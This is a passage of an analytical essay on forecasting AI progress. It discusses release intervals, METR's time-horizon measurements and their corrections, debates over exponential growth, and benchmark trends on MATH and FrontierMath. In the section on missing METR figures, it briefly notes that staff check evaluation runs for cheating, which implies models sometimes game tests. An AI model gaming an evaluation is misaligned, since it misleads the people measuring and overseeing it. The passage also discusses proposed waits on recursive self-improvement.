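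Anthropic's Opus models came out at steadier intervals. Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, with gaps of 57 and 60 days. Sullivan's 26-day figure covers some of the same months but counts all of Anthropic's flagships, not only the Opus series. Counting smaller models can shorten the interval further. Anthropic followed Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Google released three Gemini 4 models in nine days in November.

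The interval between releases is short if every model is counted. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), lists 14 OpenAI models between the start of 2026 and 18 November, or one every 23 days. The interval is much longer if only base models are counted, meaning those a developer trains from scratch before adapting them. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026) implies a gap of nearly 14 months, since GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025.

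OpenAI's release interval in 2026 could be measured as 23 days, 57 days or 14 months. At those intervals, eleven generations would take 8 months, 21 months or nearly 13 years. All three intervals could be consistent with the same rate of progress if the forecaster pairs the short interval with a small gain per generation and the long one with a large gain.

### Double counting

The usual mistake is to measure the gain per generation over years when releases were far apart, and then apply it to today's shorter interval. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Suppose that the true doubling time was seven months, or 213 days, throughout. In 2023 each release would have raised the horizon by

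$$2^{73/213} - 1 \approx 27\%$$

A forecaster who assumes that every release will bring this 27% gain would expect a doubling every 2.9 releases. At 18 days per release, the doubling time would be about 53 days. A forecast starting from April 2025 would then put the 2,000-hour date in October 2026 instead of May 2031.

The models themselves don't change in this example. If progress follows the calendar, a model released 18 days after the previous one brings a gain of only 6%, and the doubling time is still seven months.

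The mistake can also occur with a doubling time measured in calendar time. A forecaster might shorten the recent four-month figure to three because companies now release models more often, but the four-month figure already includes whatever the extra releases contributed. The gain and the interval have to come from the same models over the same period. A forecaster who expects further acceleration needs a reason other than the release schedule.

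Extrapolating the pace of model releases far enough gives absurd results. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, wrote in September 2026 that at the current pace there would be a new model every day by early 2027. If each of those releases doubled the models' time horizon, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 2,000 hours in eleven days.

### What separates a capability from its release

The release lag was sometimes short in 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, reported GPT-5.6's introduction on 26 June. General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to nearly 200 outside partners before its launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The lag for GPT-6 Astra was at least 33 days, since OpenAI published the model's results on open problems on 1 August and released it on 3 September.

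Anthropic held back its Mythos model for much longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had kept the model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At a four-month doubling time, that delay would hide one full doubling from the public. METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before inside Anthropic, and at a two-month doubling time the same delay would hide two doublings.

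Governments can add to the lag before or after a model's release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is a quarter of a doubling at the four-month rate. *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) describes the withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest public model that month, and Lawfare dates its return to 1 July. Such delays change when mathematicians outside the company can try a model on a problem, though the company's own researchers may already have done so.

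A wait before a model helps build its successor is different, because it can delay the capability itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. It would apply to using a new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A developer could still release the model to the public during that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

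These waits add up over generations. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the plan, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

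Even those totals are upper limits, because research doesn't stop during a wait. Staff can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days loses only

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress. For a model that speeds research up by half ($s = 1.5$), a 14-day wait costs about five days and a 90-day wait costs 30. Six of the longer waits would then delay the date by six months, not eighteen. Anthropic's rule also covers only models that advance the frontier, so a cheaper version of an existing model might not trigger a wait at all.

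Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. That could delay the next generation by about a third of a four-month doubling. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. If the next Claude arrives late, a forecaster will have trouble telling whether Anthropic waited on purpose or progress slowed.

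## Measured doubling times from timed tasks

Most forecasters took their doubling time from METR, which measured it by hiring people to do tasks against the clock.

### How METR timed people and models

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that the team rated at eight hours each. One task, which took people 56 minutes, is to use examples to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

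The people timed were professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR defends excluding failures for software tasks, arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the relevant expertise or not trying. The same rule would be badly misleading for a hard conjecture, where nearly every attempt fails and the one that works may be short.

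Each model then tries each task about eight times, and a program scores the results. Fitting the logistic curve described earlier to the success rates gives the model's 50% horizon. Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the horizons on a logarithmic scale:

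$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{release date}$$

The slope $b$ is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is $1/b$. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, this is 207 days, or about seven months, the figure most people quote. As a rough check, the first and last models, GPT-2 at two seconds and o3 at 110 minutes, are 11.7 doublings and 74 months apart, or 6.3 months per doubling. This is a little under seven months because o3 lies above the fitted line.

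Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates, rather than measurements, of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. If the annotators guessed too low for the easy problems, the benchmark spans more doublings than it should, and horizons appear to double faster than they do. A doubling time for mathematics based on estimated human times can be wrong in the same way.

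### A new task set and a correction

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. METR estimated the rest. It then compared the doubling times from both sets:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
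| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR didn't rerun its oldest models and used their old horizons in both fits. In the middle row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, though the two fits use mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower early points and higher late ones make the line steeper. For the 2,000-hour target, which was 10.4 doublings away in April 2025, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by almost a year.

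METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers them an improvement overall, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so neither 165 nor 131 days is the doubling time for software tasks in general.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

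The same analysis tested how much other reasonable choices would matter, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowers the model's horizon to nine hours, because its occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve and so raised the horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes.

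Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that look longest are therefore more likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem, which often changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

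### Why the newest models have no figure

As of mid-August 2026, the latest addition to METR's time-horizon chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May. METR had added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. The chart had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

Part of the explanation is that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, because it needs about a thousand runs and people have to check suspicious ones for cheating. METR doesn't promise to cover every release.

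The larger difficulty is that the tasks became too easy. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and METR introduced the warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added Mythos Preview. Ballerano (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that by September the most capable models passed almost all the long tasks. The missing figures are therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

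METR has since moved to other tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

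### Contest mathematics on METR's scale

METR's evidence on mathematics comes from its July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks. Horizons for scientific questions, programming and contest mathematics were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and they doubled every two to six months. The two mathematics benchmarks were MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and the AIME practice papers used to estimate the three-month doubling time.

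METR used scores that others had published instead of running new experiments, and supplied the human times itself. For MATH, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems drawn from all five difficulty levels and got 24 right. METR adjusted his times for his success rate at each level and used them as the human times for the whole benchmark.

The AIME has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. Kwa, who had taken it four times, assumed that the hardest question needs five times as long as the easiest, with the others spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. This puts the first question at just under five minutes and the last at about 24.

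He then adjusted the times for failed attempts. The reference contestant scores about 10 out of 15, with a 98% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 10% chance on the last. METR counts the expected time until somebody succeeds, which is roughly the time per attempt divided by the chance of success. The first question stays at about five minutes, but the last rises from 24 minutes to $24/0.1 = 240$ minutes.

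That adjustment greatly shortens the doubling time. It widens the gap between the easiest and hardest questions from 2.3 doublings to about 5.6, so the same improvement, from solving only the easiest question to solving them all, counts as more than twice as many doublings. A three-month doubling time on the adjusted scale would be roughly seven months on the unadjusted one. METR notes that the questions would also be shorter if it had used top scorers as its reference.

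Counting failures makes some sense, since a question that nine in ten good contestants miss is harder than its 24 minutes suggest. But METR doesn't count them on its software tasks, so the doubling times of three months for the AIME and about four months for software aren't measured in quite the same way. The AIME result is also noisy. A second set of scores gave a steeper trend, probably because it lacked results for models from early 2024.

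### Alexander Wei's ladder

Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, used a simpler scale when he announced the company's olympiad result in July 2025. He gave the rough time a top human needs for one problem from each of four tests: 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (grade-school problems, on which OpenAI's 2021 model scored 55%), one minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The longest time is 1,000 times the shortest, or about ten doublings.

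Wei's list gives no dates, but OpenAI's published scores supply some:

| Test | Wei's human time | OpenAI model and score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 minutes | GPT-4, 92% | March 2023 |
| MATH | 1 minute | o1, 95% | September 2024 |
| AIME | 10 minutes | o1, 74% | September 2024 |
| Olympiad | 100 minutes | unreleased model, 83% | July 2025 |

Ten doublings in 28 months is one every 2.8 months, close to METR's figure for the AIME, but the steps are very uneven. The first took 18 months, or 5.4 months per doubling. The second took no time, because OpenAI announced both of o1's scores on the same day. The third took ten months, or three months per doubling.

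The average doubling time depends on what score counts as reaching a level of difficulty. If the 55% scored on GSM8K in October 2021 counts, reaching olympiad gold took another 45 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.5 months. But the same 55% threshold should then apply to the olympiad, where Google DeepMind's specialised systems earned 67% of the points in July 2024. That shortens the interval to 33 months and the doubling time to 3.3 months.

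Wei was illustrating progress, not fitting a trend. His times are round powers of ten, and nobody timed the top humans. The first three tests require final answers, while the olympiad requires proofs. He also made the list after models had passed all four tests, so it contains no test on which their progress had stalled.

Still, the ladder is entirely about mathematics, and two more rungs would extend it to 10,000 minutes. That is about 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues used as their target. Starting from July 2025, models would reach that length in early 2027 if the doubling time were 2.8 months, and in early 2028 if it were 4.5 months.

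### Is the trend exponential?

The figures so far all assume a constant doubling time. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For models up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. An independent calculation, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, supports a steady rate over a shorter period. On that machine-learning benchmark, horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

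However, time horizons have grown faster than a steady doubling every seven months, the original estimate. The longest horizon was about five hours in November 2025. At that rate it would have reached 16 hours in November 2026, but models had already reached the limit of METR's tasks by May 2026.

It is less clear whether the rate changed once, around 2024, or keeps rising. METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later, which would happen in either case. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argued that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could also be a statistical artefact, since it depended heavily on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a very wide interval.

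The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

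This looks at first like a reason to doubt the acceleration, but I think the dates point the other way.

Lee lists time horizons for models that rose from four minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, and to three hours by August 2025. The horizon doubled every 6.3 months in the first period, mostly over the stretch that Fithian found easy. It doubled every 3.7 months in the second period, over a harder stretch.

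#### Faster than exponential

The AI Futures Project's case for shrinking doubling times rests partly on Oofou's argument that later doublings require fewer new skills, and partly on the definition of a time horizon. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth cannot reach in finite time.

The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the forecasters gave little justification for this curve and that it didn't match METR's historical data. With o3's horizon at 110 minutes, a current doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, the curve implies a two-second horizon in early 2016, three years before GPT-2 came out. The objection is weaker if doubling times start to shrink only on long tasks, where the argument about skills is most plausible.

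Later measurements fit the *AI 2027* forecast better than the first ones did. The forecast put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, which GPT-5's result had made look out of reach. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads four hours off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. By that reading, the forecast was only a few months early, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and Mythos was near the limit of what the new tasks can measure.

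METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This also suggests acceleration. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on a similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If that holds, a doubling time of four months would have fallen to about two. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, the same fall would take 19 months.

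The result depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a constant rate with a single jump at Mythos. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

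#### A sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve separately, each with its own limit. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

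A sigmoid in hours has its inflection point at half its final height. When the paper appeared in February 2026, GPT-5.2 held the record at about six hours, so if the inflection had already passed, horizons could never exceed about 12 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that same month, and within three months models were too capable for the task set to measure, which is hard to reconcile with an early inflection point.

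METR objects to fitting sigmoids because the left half of the curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This makes a fitted ceiling untrustworthy, but progress could still level off later.

#### Slower growth in computing power

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build on the observation that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress also depends on compute spending, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

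A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a return to slower growth sooner, in 2026 or 2027, and for a narrower reason. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it took up little of the computing budget. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

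No such slowdown was visible by November 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. This is some evidence against a strict link between horizons and compute. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Whitfill and colleagues' prediction concerns what happens when compute growth slows, so it remains largely untested.

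### From software to mathematics

Doubling times differ less between subjects than horizons do. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks and 38 hours on WeirdML, but horizons on both double every four to five months. In METR's comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. One exception is Tesla's self-driving software, which took about 20 months per doubling. A forecaster could reasonably use the four-month doubling time from software as a first guess for mathematics, but should not assume that the 12-hour horizon also applies.

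The guess is most reliable where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Choosing a research question resembles METR's evaluation-design task more than an AIME exam. Newsroom America reports that models such as Opus 5.5 had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that task, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

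Real work also differs from test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only slightly, from about 13 minutes to 16.

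Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well below the range of the data. But Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He concludes that METR's chart, extended with recent benchmark scores, overstates by a factor of more than 30 the length of real tasks that models can do reliably. Some of that gap arises because task length depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

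Completion times vary in the same way in mathematics, where a lemma that takes a specialist an afternoon might take a mathematician from another field weeks. Low reliability does less harm there than in tasks such as launching a training run, where a mistake wastes expensive computing time. A model that fails to prove a lemma four times out of five can try again, provided that a person or program can recognise a correct proof. For checkable problems, the 50% trend is therefore a better guide than the 80% trend, and even the 50% trend may be too cautious.

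Timed software tasks are least useful for forecasting when models will solve long problems. The contest problems in METR's 2025 comparison take people hours at most, and METR named FrontierMath as a benchmark to try next because its ceiling is much higher. An open problem may not have a meaningful human completion time, but a forecaster who assumes it would take 2,000 hours is extending the trend to a task more than 60 times as long as any in the suite behind Time Horizon 1.1.

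## Score trends on mathematics benchmarks

Instead of extrapolating from METR's timed tasks, a forecaster can extrapolate scores on mathematics benchmarks whose problems have known answers. These benchmarks are closer to research mathematics than METR's tasks are, and developers publish scores on them with most major releases. The scores are percentages, so they need to be converted before they are extrapolated.

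### Why a percentage cannot keep doubling

Percentage scores can't double many times, as time horizons can, because they stop at 100%. OpenAI's 2021 model scored 55% on grade-school problems, which is already too high to double. When scores on a test get close to the maximum, developers switch to a harder one. They moved from grade-school problems to the SAT, where OpenAI's top model of 2023 scored 700 out of 800 in maths, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Each switch starts a new series of percentages that can't be read as a continuation of the old one.

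The usual solution is to work with odds. A model that solves a share $p$ of the problems has odds of $p/(1-p)$, which can double indefinitely. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds of a benchmark score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. They are 0 at a score of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. If log-odds rise at a steady rate, the percentage score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle.

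Take FrontierMath Tier 4, on which Epoch AI tests models with 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of them in October 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March 2026, 145 days later. The score tripled, from 12.5% to 37.5%. If it tripled again over the next 145 days, it would be 112.5% in late July, which is impossible. A straight line through the percentages gives 62.5% in late July, but passes 100% in March 2027. In log-odds, the two scores are

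$$\ln\frac{6}{42} \approx -1.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{18}{30} \approx -0.51$$

The log-odds of the score rose by 1.44, so the odds doubled about every 70 days. Another gain of the same size would bring the log-odds to 0.92, a score of 72%, in late July 2026. If the trend continued, the score would reach 90% in early December and approach 100% without ever reaching it.

The 70 days are a doubling time for the odds, not for the time horizon, so it would be a mistake to use them in $T = n \times d$ with a target in hours. The figure is also imprecise, because each problem is worth two percentage points. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had wrongly rejected one of GPT-5 Pro's answers, and counting seven problems solved instead of six raises the doubling time to 80 days.

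### One scale for many benchmarks

Log-odds on two benchmarks can rise at different speeds even when the models improve at the same rate. A small improvement takes a model from solving almost none of a benchmark's problems to almost all of them if the problems are about equally hard, but adds only a few points if their difficulty varies widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, allow for this by giving each benchmark its own difficulty and steepness:

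$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from METR's formula, $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and steepness of benchmark $b$. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The log-odds of the score are $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, so on any benchmark, dividing a gain in log-odds by $\alpha_b$ gives the gain in capability.

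The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, was assigned a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

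Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizons and found a close relationship ($R^2 = 0.85$):

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

A year's gain of 0.55 therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, giving a doubling time of about four months. (Ho and colleagues give five months in their main text but calculate four in a footnote.) The four-month figure matches METR's recent rate, but the two are not fully independent because the conversion is based on METR's horizons. FrontierMath scores alone correlated even more closely with time horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.97, but only about ten models had both figures, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are easy to get from so few models.

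On the common scale, the best fit with one bend shows the rate of progress almost doubling in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. However, on simulated data with no acceleration, the same method wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Extending the trend line in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

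The scale is least reliable for the hardest tests, which is a more serious problem for forecasts of research mathematics. Suppose the best model scores 2%, a log-odds of −3.89. If the test's steepness is 5, the model is 0.78 units short of a 50% score, or 17 months at 0.55 units a year. If the steepness is 10, the gap is only eight and a half months. When every model scores close to zero, the data can hardly distinguish a steepness of 5 from one of 10. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make the forecast date too late.

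### The $10^{35}$-parameter forecast

An early extrapolation on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, overestimated the model size needed by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published the 12,500 problems in March 2021 in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The best model they tested scored 6.9%, and they concluded that, on a log-linear trend, "models would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to achieve 40% accuracy on MATH". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, had 175 billion, or a little over $10^{11}$.

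The scores of their four GPT-2 models roughly reproduce the figure:

| Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

Making the model 15 times larger raised its score by 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 6.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly $10^{35}$ parameters. This extrapolation is based on data that cover little more than one tenfold increase.

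The choice of curve greatly affects an extrapolation this long. A straight line in log-odds through the smallest and largest of the four models reaches 40% at about $10^{19}$ parameters, 16 orders of magnitude fewer than the forecast. A model that size would still have been far too large to build, so a better curve alone would not have made the forecast accurate.

Models passed 40% in June 2022, 15 months later. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% when it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. It scored 33.6% with one solution per problem, so the June 2022 date holds only if a forecaster allows repeated attempts.

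The extrapolation had varied the model's size and held nearly everything else fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every GPT-2 model the same mathematical training material and had it state a final answer without any working. They also tried asking for the working first, but this lowered the largest GPT-2's score to 5.3%, because an early mistake tended to derail the rest. Minerva's results show how much factors other than size mattered. Its smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% with one solution per problem, while GPT-3, more than 20 times larger, had scored 5.2%. Size also helped more with Minerva's methods. Between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, each tenfold increase added about 11 points, more than eight times the gain in the 2021 data.

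Hendrycks and colleagues stated their assumption and did not forecast a date. They said real progress would need new algorithms, and they had already found that extra maths training helped a small model about as much as making it 130 times larger. It would therefore be a mistake to read their figure as a forecast that a 40% score was decades away. A trend plotted against calendar time, like METR's, avoids this particular error because it includes new methods at whatever rate they have been arriving.

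### FrontierMath from 2% to saturation

FrontierMath was meant to remain a useful test for longer than MATH. Its original 300 problems are now called Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI added the 50 problems of Tier 4 in July 2025. Twelve problems are public, and Epoch AI calculates scores from the rest. Answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can't guess them.

In autumn 2024 the best models solved about 2% of FrontierMath problems, according to the Russian news site Newsinfo. This figure must refer to the original problems, because Tier 4 didn't exist yet. OpenAI reported a much higher score for o3 that December, but Epoch AI had no part in that test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of problems.

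Scores also depend on how much a model may write before answering. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 under Epoch AI's original limit and 29% when the limit was ten times higher. Epoch AI adopted the higher limit in November 2025 and reran only some recent models. If a trend line combines results from before and after the change, some of the apparent progress is due to the higher limit.

The table tracks scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. The figures up to March 2026 come from Epoch AI's page for the old version, its October 2025 comparison, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The June scores come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the last score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

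| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | | 2% | old |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% | old |
| late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | old |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% | old |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | old |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | new |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% | new |

Grok 4's score is probably too low, because network errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts and Epoch AI generally marked those attempts wrong. Differences of a few points mean little, since the standard error on Gemini 3 Pro's 19% is six points. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem.

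Some releases barely raised the Tier 4 score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 14.6% on Tier 4, one problem more than GPT-5.1 Thinking's 12.5%. On Tiers 1–3, the score rose nine points, from 31.0% to 40.3%. A month later, GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of the same generation that uses more computing power, scored 31% on Tier 4. A forecaster measuring the gain per generation on Tier 4 could have found either almost no progress or a doubling, depending on which version they compared.

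Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, the same as Fable 5. But on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computer work, OpenAI reported scores of 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The model had clearly improved at some tasks, but Tier 4 had only five unsolved problems left and was poorly suited to measuring that improvement.

The results don't suggest that OpenAI's models had seen the answers to FrontierMath problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the statements and solutions of 28 of the old version's 48 private Tier 4 problems, but its models did better on the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't, while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%.

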